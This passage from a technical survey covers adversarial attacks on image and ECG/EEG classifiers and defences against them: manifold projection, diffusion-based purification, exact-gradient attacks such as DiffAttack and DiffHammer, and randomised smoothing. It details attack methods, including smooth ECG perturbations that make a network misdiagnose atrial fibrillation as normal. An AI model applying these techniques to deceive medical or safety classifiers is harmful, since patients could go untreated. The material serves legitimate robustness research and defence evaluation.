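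A generator's range is usually curved or broken into pieces, and projection can then move nearby inputs farther apart. Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the generator can produce only −1 and +1, one for each class. Projection sends −0.01 to −1 and 0.01 to +1, so a change of 0.02 changes the predicted class even though the classifier labels both outputs correctly. Here the reconstruction error η is 0.99 for both inputs and the change ε is 0.02, so 2η + ε = 2, which is exactly the distance between the outputs. No smaller bound than 2η + ε could therefore hold for every generator.

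Rejection solves the problem in this case. With η = 0.5, the defence accepts only inputs within 0.5 of −1 or +1, so an attacker would have to cross a gap of 1. More generally, if f labels all generated images correctly and those of different classes are at least 2η + ε apart, a change within the budget can't move an accepted input from one class to another, so projection with rejection is provably robust at that budget.

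### Generators that join separate classes

Ordinary generators do not leave such gaps, because a continuous generator that draws its latent codes from a single Gaussian distribution has a connected range. If it can produce both a 4 and a 9, a path of generated images connects them, and any classifier's label must change somewhere along that path. Some almost identical generated images therefore get different labels. The property that Invert-and-Classify needs can hold around most clean images but not everywhere on the range.

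*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) proves that if the latent codes come from fewer Gaussian clusters than the data has separate pieces, the generator produces points in the gaps between those pieces with noticeable probability. Projection can then return a point that belongs to no class, like the ambiguous images that Chen and colleagues saw in Defense-GAN.

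They tested this on points in a plane, where each class lies along its own curve. They moved each test point 0.2 off its curve, at right angles, ran Invert-and-Classify and measured how far the result was from the original point. They compared generators that had one latent cluster too few with generators that had a cluster for each class, for which a search started from each cluster. The table gives the average distances.

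| Data | One cluster too few | One cluster per class |
|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Spirals | 1.52 | 0.44 |
| Circles | 0.70 | 0.18 |

With too few clusters, the repair left points at least three times as far from the originals as the perturbation had. Some searches started on the wrong curve and stayed there, and others ended in a gap. Using one cluster per class cut the error by more than two thirds, but on the spirals the repair still left points farther from the originals than the perturbation had. In real data, the number of separate pieces is unknown, and a single class may have several.

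Fawzi and colleagues showed how close generated images are to a change of label if the latent code has many dimensions. Let L be the most that the generator stretches any distance between codes. If no class makes up more than half of the data, then for any classifier

share of generated images within r of a change of label ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(r/L)²/2)

At r = 2L, this share is at least 83%. A random code with d dimensions has a length of about √d. If the images have the same typical length and L = 1, a perturbation of length 2 is about 20% of an image's length when d = 100 and 2% when d = 10,000.

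The theorem applies to every classifier, including one that is always right, so some of these changes must alter the true class. For the CIFAR-10 generator, it implies that a change of at most about 10% of the typical image length can alter the label of a quarter of images. The ordinary network in the table above changed its answer at 0.59%, so the theorem leaves room for much more robust classifiers.

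### Searching for the worst pair

To test whether a classifier is reliable enough for Invert-and-Classify, Jalal and colleagues search for the pair of latent codes that solves

max over z and z′ of ℓ( f(G(z)), f(G(z′)) ), subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₂ ≤ 2η + ε

Here ℓ measures how much the classifier's outputs differ. They call this the overpowered attack because the attacker chooses both images and, in effect, also chooses which reconstruction the defence's search returns. The maximum covers every pair of accepted inputs within ε of each other and every reconstruction the search might return. If this maximum is small, no attack within the budget can change the defended system's output by much.

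Gradient descent may miss the worst pair, so a failed search doesn't prove that no bad pair exists. The test can also be too strict, because neither image has to resemble a real one and the two may lie on opposite sides of a true class boundary.

Jalal and colleagues ran the search on a gender classifier for celebrity photographs, with a distance limit of about 1.57, or an average squared difference of 0.0002 per colour value. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the pairs met a somewhat looser limit, and the classifier gave different labels to 57% of those. They then trained the classifier to give similar outputs for such pairs. When they repeated the search, the classifier still gave different labels to 22% of pairs, but the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between its outputs fell from 2.47 to 0.08. The training had mostly made the classifier less certain near the boundary.

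### Training on the worst pairs

The Robust Manifold Defense, also by Jalal and colleagues, uses these pairs in adversarial training:

min over θ of [ μ · (loss on the worst pair within 2η + 2ε) + (1 − μ) · (average loss on training images) ]

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters and μ sets the balance between the two goals. Despite its origin in a projection defence, the method retrains the classifier and uses the generator only during training. The attacker's side of the problem may also be easier to solve, because a latent code has far fewer dimensions than an image.

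On MNIST, they modified the procedure. They started with a classifier hardened by Mądry and colleagues' method, searched for 50 pairs and took one small training step to bring the outputs for each pair closer together. They then ran five more passes of ordinary adversarial training and repeated the cycle about ten times. Using too many generated pairs could make the classifier fit quirks of the generator and guess at random on real images.

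Under 40-step PGD with an L2 budget of 1.5, accuracy was 96.26%, compared with 91.88% for TRADES, the best earlier method. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. At a budget of 2.5, accuracy was 95.21%, compared with 69.59% for TRADES.

These 2019 results warrant caution because Jalal and colleagues tested the new classifier only with PGD, using up to 100 steps. Raising the perturbation budget from 1.5 to 2.5 lowered its accuracy by only one point, whereas TRADES lost 22 points. The new classifier may be that robust, but such a small drop can also be a sign of obfuscated gradients, which gradient-free attacks would help detect.

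*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) keeps the usual L∞ budget around real images but changes the attack used in training. Each step of the attack increases the classifier's loss, with a penalty for moving away from the correct class's manifold. Distance from the manifold is measured in the classifier's internal features.

In *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept the search for a latent code but replaced the GAN with a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that can generate an image in one step. Their search compares visual structure as well as individual pixels and penalises codes that stray from the distribution used in training. The defence then takes a vote over several reconstructions. On CIFAR-10, they report accuracy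 up to 18.73 percentage points higher than that of earlier defences under PGD combined with expectation over transformation. An attack tailored to the defence also had little success, which they took as evidence that adversarial examples are hard to make in the latent space of a good generative model.

### Adversarial examples on and off the manifold

Most ordinary adversarial examples seem to lie off the manifold, as the case for projection assumes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric reason in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and changed it until a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. Images made this way varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class varied in only 10 to 20. A region that fills almost the whole space passes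 close to every image, so an attacker has many directions to choose from. Projection onto an accurate model of natural images would remove most of those directions.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) measured the directions that attacks take. They generated a data set of letters from 1,000 fonts by rotating, shifting and scaling them, so they knew the manifold exactly. PGD examples left the manifold almost at right angles, and projecting them back nearly always returned the original image. However, the projection used the correct letter and font, which a defender would not know. In a similar test on handwritten characters, with a rough local approximation of the manifold, the examples also left it nearly at right angles.

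They then searched for on-manifold adversarial examples. They encoded an image as a latent code, changed each value of the code by up to 0.3 to increase the classifier's loss, and decoded the result. They used a separate generative model for each class to keep the true class the same. The attack was harder than an ordinary one but still succeeded. It changed the thickness of a letter, removed the tail of an 8 or took the collar off a pullover, rather than adding noise.

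When Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, both the classifier's test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors that an attacker has deliberately searched for. More training data barely affected the success rate of regular attacks, except on adversarially trained classifiers. The on-manifold result is encouraging for projection because it suggests that better training could reduce the errors that remain after an accurate repair. But a lower average error does not guarantee that a particular image is safe from an attacker who searches for the remaining errors.

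Training with on-manifold examples reduced test error considerably when the manifold was known, but less so on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate. Mixing these examples into regular adversarial training improved accuracy on clean images but reduced robustness to regular attacks, whereas Jalal and colleagues reported a gain with their pairs.

Attackers now use generative models to exploit the errors that remain after projection. *NatADiff* (2025) makes adversarial images with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Purification stopped PGD examples but did not meaningfully reduce the success of these images. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) describes an attack that suppresses the off-manifold part of a perturbation while staying within the usual budget.

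### Data that allow a robust classifier

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small part of the input space. If a classifier has an error rate of at most δ under attack with an L2 budget of ε, then at least 1 − δ of some class's probability must lie in a set whose volume is at most e^(−nε) times that of the region the classifier assigns to that class, where n is the number of input dimensions. For images with 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, e^(−nε) is about 10⁻³⁴.

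A robust classifier exists if the classes are both concentrated and well separated. Concentration alone is not enough, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Suppose each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own small set, and at most γ of its probability within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under attack, though the theorem gives no general way to find it.

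Pal and colleagues built a reconstruction defence with a provable guarantee for data close to several flat subspaces, one for each class. Their classifier reconstructs an input from a few training examples and takes a vote among those examples' labels. The label provably cannot change within a certified region around the input. This region can include large changes in some directions and exclude smaller ones in others, because it is not a ball. On MNIST, they found perturbations inside the certified region that defeated a classifier protected by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote. The comparison favoured their method because they looked only at attacks within its own certified region. The proof also requires clean training examples to lie exactly on the subspaces, which real images may not do.

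*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) certifies classifiers against changes along a learned manifold instead of in every direction, so it can cover meaningful changes that are larger than those ordinary smoothing covers. Such a certificate could in principle give Invert-and-Classify the property it lacks, if it covered every generated image within 2η + ε of the reconstruction.

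## Diffusion models as the reconstructor

Most recent purification defences replace the autoencoder or GAN with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which most later work builds on, and reported 71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Stronger attacks have since reduced that figure to about 45%, and to less than 25% if the attacker may submit the same image ten times.

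### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure mixes the input with random noise and then runs a diffusion model trained on clean images to remove the noise, and ideally the perturbation with it. Let x be the input and n a set of independent standard normal random numbers, one for each pixel value. The noisy image at time t* is

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · n, where α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds)

Time t runs from 0 to 1, and β sets how fast noise is added. Over that span, α falls from 1, which leaves the image untouched, to close to 0, which leaves almost only noise. DiffPure stops adding noise early, at t* = 0.1 in its main CIFAR-10 test.

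The diffusion model is a network that learns to predict the noise in a noisy image. Its prediction n̂ gives an estimate of the clean image:

x̂ = (x(t) − √(1 − α(t)) · n̂) / √α(t)

DiffPure moves back from t* to 0 in many small steps instead of relying on one such estimate. At each step, it calls the network and adds a little fresh noise. The classifier then labels the result. Because the noise is random, the same input produces a different reconstruction every time.

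Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and α(t*) = 0.9. An L∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.063, which mixing in noise shrinks to 0.060. The noise at each pixel is typically 0.32, about five times as large. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and altered images grow steadily closer as noise is added.

Their theorem does not establish how close the distributions are at t*. In this example, the noise hides the perturbation at any single pixel but not across the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that uses the full budget everywhere still has an L2 norm of 3.3 after mixing, while the noise along its direction is typically only 0.32. The perturbation is therefore still present, and the defence works only if the diffusion model does not reconstruct it as part of the image. Similarly, Li, Sun and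 colleagues (2024) argue in *ADBM* that clean and altered images often remain noticeably different after the noise is added, although DiffPure's reverse process assumes that they are nearly the same.

### Choosing the noise level

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases the content of the image. A formula that Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, quote from earlier work shows why. For an ideal diffusion model, and ignoring the random shift from the added noise, the probability that input x comes back as image u is proportional to

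p(u) · exp( −α(t*) · ‖u − x‖₂² / (2(1 − α(t*))) )

The first factor is the probability of u among clean images. The second falls as u gets further from the input. Suppose image A is 1 unit from the input, and image B is 2 units away but 1,000 times as probable among clean images. At α = 0.9, the model is about 730 times as likely to return A. At α = 0.5, which means more noise, it is about 220 times as likely to return B. With little noise the model mostly copies its input, and with a lot of noise it tends to return a typical image, which may belong to another class.

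Nie and colleagues also bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean original. With high probability, it is at most

‖δ‖₂ + C · √(1/α(t*) − 1) + ½ S · ln(1/α(t*))

where δ is the perturbation, C depends mainly on the number of pixels, and S limits the size of the model's corrections. The last two terms grow with the noise, which is the cost of adding too much. But the bound is never smaller than the perturbation itself, as Li and colleagues point out, so it cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the original.

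The experiments show the same trade-off. When Nie and colleagues raised t* from 0.075 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under one attack rose from 77.4% to 81.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.0% to 89.0%. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same pattern on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. With more noise, accuracy under attack falls again because the classifier can no longer recognise the images. Stronger perturbations need more noise, but the defender has to choose t* without knowing the attack, much as they have to choose the number of search steps in Defense-GAN.

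### Comparison with an autoencoder and a GAN search

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with reconstructors that, unlike it, use a short latent code and look for the closest image a generator can produce. They tested the defences on a classifier that decides whether a celebrity is wearing glasses. The attack combined BPDA with averaging over random runs, under an L∞ budget of 16. The table gives percentage accuracy.

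| Reconstructor | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| GAN, search for the latent code | 97.8 | 10.8 |
| GAN, encoder followed by a search | 99.4 | 26.4 |
| GAN, encoder alone | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| Diffusion model, t* = 0.5 | 93.8 | 90.6 |

The reconstructors that preserved clean images best did badly under attack, probably because they also copied the perturbation. Adding a search after the GAN's encoder raised accuracy by five points on clean images but lowered it by 49 points under attack. Defense-GAN's longest searches had a milder version of this problem.

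The diffusion model's lead in this test is probably inflated, because DiffPure kept 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against BPDA, far more than it kept against later attacks.

### The first claims

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure mainly with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and averaged gradients over 20 random runs. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8, DiffPure was 70.6% accurate with one classifier and 71.3% with a larger one. The best adversarially trained model with the smaller classifier's architecture and no extra training data reached 65.2%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4, DiffPure raised the best result for a ResNet-50 classifier from 37.9% to 40.9%. Each figure came from only 512 test images because the attacks were slow.

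DiffPure's advantage was larger when the attack differed from the one used in adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against L∞ attacks was 49.0% accurate under such an attack, 19.2% under an L2 attack and 4.8% under one that bends the image slightly. DiffPure's accuracy under the same three attacks was 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0%.

These results depended on how well the attacker could compute gradients. Purification can run a deep network hundreds of times, and ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate result in memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs only a fixed amount of memory. This gradient is accurate only if the numerical errors in solving that equation are small.

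"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification", which introduced DiffPure, also tested the defence without random noise in the reverse steps. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 89.0% to 90.8%, but accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. The paper credits the randomness with making the defence more robust. The randomness may instead have mostly made the attack less effective, and later re-evaluations support this explanation.

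### Re-evaluation with full gradients

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) computed the gradient through the whole purification process without running out of memory. Their program runs the purification once and stores only the image at each step. It then works backwards, repeating one step at a time to recover the intermediate values needed for that step's gradient. Memory use stayed almost constant for processes of up to 1,000 steps.

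DiffAttack gives the attacker a second goal because the gradient could vanish over so many diffusion steps. Besides fooling the classifier, the attack pushes the image at each reverse step away from its counterpart in the forward process, which makes the reconstruction less accurate. DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.6% to 46.9% with the smaller classifier and from 71.3% to 45.3% with the larger one. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 40.9% to 28.1%.

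Other researchers reached similar figures with different methods. In 2023, Lee and Kim computed gradients through a shortened reverse process with fewer, longer steps, and used PGD with averaging over random runs. This left 51.1% accuracy. Li and colleagues used the full gradient, 200 steps of PGD and 20 random runs per step, and measured 45.8%. Doubling the number of runs gave 45.6% and doubling the number of steps gave 46.2%, so more runs or steps would probably not have made this attack stronger.

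Such tests require a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* describes an attack on a purifier with only nine diffusion steps, which took two days on two data-centre graphics processors. The attack started from 64 correctly classified images and reduced estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. A defence can therefore look robust simply because its developers lacked the computing resources to attack it properly.

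### Testing a random defence more than once

Most of these evaluations purified each finished adversarial example once and checked the label, which ignores the risk that an attacker will resubmit the example until it works. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) purified each image ten times and reported both the average accuracy over all ten results and the worst-of-ten accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if all ten labels are right.

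Attacks usually average gradients over random runs, but if some purifications fail when the image changes in one direction and others fail only when it changes in the opposite direction, their gradients can cancel out. DiffHammer therefore estimates which of the sampled purifications share a weakness, gives their gradients more weight and repeats the estimate at each step. To save time, it adds up the gradients at the purified images and sends the total back through one representative purification. It came close to its best result within 10 to 30 steps.

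On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 42.5% and its worst-of-ten accuracy, the share of images labelled correctly in all ten runs, to 22.7%. If every image had the same 42.5% chance of a correct label, only about 0.02% would be labelled correctly all ten times. DiffPure therefore labelled many images correctly almost every time but often mislabelled others. Even without an attack, its worst-of-ten accuracy was 76.6%, so it mislabelled almost a quarter of clean images at least once.

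Kassis and colleagues then found errors in earlier code for computing the gradients. Some programs rounded the time steps differently on the way forward and the way back, and others averaged over too few random runs. Some purifiers guide the reconstruction by comparing each step with the original input, and the code left out the gradients that pass through this comparison. MimicDiffusion, a defence that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, had reported about 92% accuracy under attack. With the missing gradients restored, its accuracy on the worst of 128 purifications was below 5%.

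With corrected gradients, a standard attack reduced DiffPure's worst-of-ten accuracy to 17.2%. Kassis and colleagues also tested a safer way to use the defence, purifying the image several times and taking a majority vote, which gave 39.5% accuracy under the same attack. On ImageNet with a budget of 4, one classifier's accuracy was 12.1% on the worst-of-ten measure and 29.7% with the majority vote.

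The table gathers the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the larger classifier and an L∞ budget of 8.

| Evaluation | How it counted a success for the defence | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | one purification | 71.3 |
| Lee and Kim | one purification | 51.1 |
| Kang and colleagues | one purification | 45.3 |
| Li and colleagues | one purification | 45.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | average of ten | 42.5 |
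| Wang and colleagues | all ten correct | 22.7 |
| Kassis and colleagues | all ten correct | 17.2 |
| Kassis and colleagues | majority of ten | 39.5 |

Researchers still disagree about which attack works best. Kassis and colleagues argue that exact gradients make the special techniques in DiffAttack and DiffHammer unnecessary. Under majority voting, corrected versions of DiffAttack, DiffHammer and the standard attack all left DiffPure with between 38.3% and 39.5% accuracy. On the worst-of-ten measure, however, DiffHammer left 10.2% and the standard attack 17.2%. Kassis and colleagues attribute this difference to random variation, but it amounts to 18 of 256 images, which is a lot to explain by chance.

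They also explain the failures theoretically. Purification should return natural images, but only if the diffusion model estimates correctly at every step. The model is a neural network, and an attacker who follows the gradient through the whole system can find inputs that make its estimates wrong. The theorem does not predict how far accuracy will fall, so the evidence against DiffPure is mainly experimental.

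### Smooth changes across many pixels

Majority voting gave some protection because noise easily masks sharp changes to individual pixels. Kassis and colleagues therefore designed an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together. It passes the image through a chain of blurring filters, which have separate settings for each pixel and are tuned to fool the defended classifier. The attack limits LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares the features a neural network extracts from two images, instead of using an Lp budget.

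This low-frequency attack left DiffPure with at most 3.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. Putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier did not help, with accuracy at 0.8%. These figures are not comparable with those for an L∞ budget of 8, because the attack may change pixels by more than that. They show that a purifier tuned to small, noise-like perturbations can fail on smoother, barely noticeable ones.

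### New purifiers and how their developers tested them

ADBM, the defence that Li and colleagues proposed, retrains the diffusion model to expect a perturbation. At time t, the training image is

√α(t) · x + √(1 − α(t)) · n + c(t) · δ, where c(t) = α(t*) (1 − α(t)) / ( √α(t) (1 − α(t*)) )

At t*, c equals √α(t*), so the perturbation δ is present in full, as in a noisy adversarial example. At t = 0, c is zero and the perturbation is gone. The network learns to predict the noise and the remaining perturbation together, so subtracting its prediction leaves the clean image. Li and colleagues made the perturbations with three steps of PGD against a fixed classifier. Retraining took about a tenth as many steps as training the original model.

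Under their full-gradient attack on CIFAR-10, ADBM raised accuracy from DiffPure's 42.2% to 47.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92.5% to 91.9%. These figures are for a faster version with five reverse steps. With a single step, ADBM still reached 45.7%. ADBM gives up one of purification's main attractions, which is learning only from clean images. But an ADBM model trained with one classifier worked about as well with two others.

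Li and colleagues proved that ADBM would remove perturbations perfectly if its training loss reached zero. A real model's loss stays above zero, and an attacker can search for the perturbations it removes least well.

Later work on purifiers has mostly used stronger tests. *NADD* (2026) limits its diffusion process to 38 steps so that an attacker can compute the full gradient, and its evaluation uses PGD averaged over 20 random runs. *TARO* was tested against the low-frequency attack, which reduced the accuracy of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. TARO remained substantially more accurate, including on examples made for DiffPure, but the test that attacked TARO directly covered only 64 images. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) provides a general tool for exact-gradient attacks on purifiers with many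 random steps.

An attack can miss stronger perturbations even when its gradients are exact. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested purifiers that clean up images of web pages before an AI agent reads them, using an attack that passed gradients through every denoising step. When the attack ran for longer on 20 pages, accuracy fell by a further 2.5 percentage points for one purifier and 15 for another. On ten pages with a perturbation budget of 128 on the 0–255 pixel scale, accuracy was still 30% and 35%. A budget that large lets an attacker turn the whole page grey, so the attack may have missed stronger perturbations.

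### Purification and adversarial training compared

Li and colleagues tested both kinds of defence on CIFAR-10 with classifiers of the same size. The adversarially trained model in the table was trained only against L∞ attacks, using about 50 million extra images generated by a diffusion model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Defence | Clean images | L∞, budget 8 | L1, budget 12 | L2, budget 1 |
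|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.3 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

On the most common test, the L∞ budget of 8, adversarial training is 23 points ahead of ADBM. The adversarially trained model is also deterministic, so resubmitting an image does not help the attacker. Diffusion models have so far improved L∞ robustness more by supplying training images than by repairing inputs. Purification does much better under the other two norms, which the adversarial training did not cover. A defender who knows what kind of attack to expect therefore has good reason to prefer adversarial training, while purification offers weaker protection that is more even across attack types.

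In this comparison, Li and colleagues chose the more damaging attack for each kind of defence, using AutoAttack on the adversarially trained models and PGD with averaging on the purifiers.

Purification also looks better when the attacker cannot compute gradients. On SVHN, Li and colleagues ran three attacks that only query the system and one that transfers examples from an undefended classifier. Average accuracy was 93.2% for ADBM, 92.2% for DiffPure and 81.4% for the best adversarially trained model.

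Combining DiffPure with adversarial training has given mixed results. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure improved an adversarially trained classifier, but Wang and colleagues, using stronger tests, usually found that it made such classifiers less robust. One classifier was 60.0% accurate under attack by itself, but adding DiffPure lowered its average accuracy to 51.8% and its worst-of-ten accuracy to about 35%. The purifier adds noise and small errors that the classifier was not trained to handle, and its randomness gives the attacker more chances.

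### A guarantee from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over many noisy copies of an input, can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the predicted class. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Suppose the most likely class has a probability of at least p_A, and every other class has a probability of at most p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the label stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

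R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal random number falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

For given class probabilities, the worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between two classes. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the input, or 0.64. An attacker who moves the input that distance straight towards the boundary leaves half of the copies on the correct side.

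An ordinary classifier performs badly on very noisy images, which makes p_A small. Denoised smoothing therefore uses a denoiser to clean each noisy copy before the classifier sees it. The proof covers the denoiser and classifier as one system, so it holds even if the attacker knows both completely. It also holds however badly the denoiser works, though a poor one will lower p_A and shrink the radius. The reconstruction bound in Invert-and-Classify gives no such guarantee about the label.

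Diffusion models fit this role well because they already learn to remove normal noise. As *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) recounts, Carlini and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues used them to improve certified robustness in 2022 and 2023. The defender only needs to find the time t at which the model expects the right amount of noise, which is where

(1 − α(t)) / α(t) = σ²

For σ = 0.5, measured on the model's pixel scale, this gives α = 0.8. The defender multiplies the noisy image by √0.8 and gives it to the diffusion model, which can estimate the clean image in a single step.

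Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates a lower limit by sampling. Even if every copy gets the same label, the number of copies limits the radius the defender can certify. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the limit is 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. Each copy needs its own pass through the denoiser and the classifier, which makes large radii slow to certify. A single run of DiffPure, or a vote over ten runs, gives no comparable guarantee.

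The certificate also covers only small L2 changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees that the label won't change when every value moves by up to 0.0115, or about three steps on the 0–255 scale. The usual L∞ budget is eight steps. Kassis and colleagues add that changes people cannot see may still lie outside the radius, as smooth ones often do. The theorem guarantees only that the label stays the same, so it can also certify a wrong label on a clean input.

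## How ECG and EEG classifiers are attacked

Smooth perturbations, which got past DiffPure on images even with majority voting, also suit attacks on ECG and EEG recordings. Clinicians view these recordings as lines, where a jagged change stands out but a gradual change of the same size can pass for part of the signal.

### The signals and the classifiers

An ECG records the voltage between electrodes on the skin as the heart beats. As Wiedeman and Wang (2022) explain in *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification*, a healthy beat starts with the P wave, when the heart's upper chambers activate. The QRS complex, a tall, sharp spike, follows when the lower chambers activate, and the T wave appears as they recover. Hospital ECGs traditionally have 12 leads, which show the same beats from different angles, while a smartwatch records only one.

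Some ECG classifiers label the rhythm of a whole recording, for example as normal or as atrial fibrillation, in which the heart's upper chambers fire abnormally fast. Others label each heartbeat. At 300 samples per second, a common rate, a 30-second single-lead recording contains 9,000 values, about three times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

An EEG has one channel for each electrode or pair of electrodes on the scalp. The data sets below have 18 to 62 channels, typically sampled 128 to 256 times per second. Medical classifiers detect, for example, whether a four-second window contains a seizure. In a brain-computer interface, which lets people control a device with brain signals, a classifier might identify which hand the user is imagining moving.

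### Removing square-wave artefacts

PGD's fixed steps leave many samples at the limit of the perturbation budget, either +ε or −ε. Where a run at +ε meets a run at −ε, the ECG trace jumps by 2ε between two samples, which are about 3 milliseconds apart at 300 samples per second. The result looks like a square wave, which a heart does not produce. In an image, the same pattern would be a faint difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels.

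Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) removed these artefacts in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. The attacker optimises a signal θ that may be jagged, but adds only a smoothed version of it to the recording x:

x′(θ) = x + (1/5) · Σᵢ θ ∗ K(sᵢ, σᵢ)

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces each sample with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. K(s, σ) is a Gaussian kernel, a set of s weights that add up to 1. The weight of a neighbour j samples away is proportional to exp(−j²/2σ²), so nearer samples count for more. The attack averages the results of five kernels, from the narrowest (s = 5, σ = 1) to the widest (s = 19, σ = 10). At 300 samples per second, the widest covers about 63 milliseconds.

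PGD then adjusts θ instead of x′ and keeps each value of θ between −10 and 10. If θ alternates between +10 and −10 from one sample to the next, the narrowest kernel reduces it to about ±0.23, which has almost no effect on the recording. If θ stays at +10 over many samples, the kernel leaves it unchanged. The attacker therefore has to find changes that last for several samples.

Han and colleagues used 8,528 single-lead ECG recordings, of 9 to about 60 seconds each, from a 2017 competition on detecting atrial fibrillation. They attacked a 13-layer network that was 88% accurate on the test recordings. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. For recordings of atrial fibrillation, the target label was always "normal", an error that could leave a patient untreated and at risk of a stroke.

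Two clinicians then compared 250 pairs of original and altered recordings, and on average judged 246.5 pairs to belong to the same class. In another test, they correctly picked out the altered recording from each pair 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% of the time with the smooth attack, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The smoothing weakens the attack only slightly. Wiedeman and Wang tested both attacks on the same competition data, against a group of networks that jointly classify each recording. The attacks targeted only one network in the group, so they had to transfer to the others. The table shows the group's accuracy in percent.

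| Budget | PGD | Smooth attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| 10 | 72.5 | 74.9 |
| 50 | 10.9 | 16.2 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 5.4 |

At a budget of 10, the smooth attack lowered the group's accuracy by only nine points. Han and colleagues, by contrast, changed most diagnoses when they attacked a single network directly. Larger perturbations transferred much better.

### What counts as a small change to a signal

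An L∞ budget for an ECG can be stated as a voltage. Jia and Liao (2025) note in *SCAR* that earlier attacks typically stayed within 10 microvolts, which is a tenth of a millimetre on standard ECG paper (10 mm per millivolt). EEG researchers often rescale each channel by its own standard deviation, so the same budget can correspond to different voltages in different patients.

Lp norms do not measure smoothness. The perturbations (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have the same size under every Lp norm, but one makes the line jagged and the other only raises it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) proposed a different measure in *ECGadv*:

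d(δ) = variance of the differences δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁

It gives 0.04 for the jagged perturbation and 0 for the constant one. It also gives 0 for a steady ramp of any height, so it does not limit amplitude by itself.

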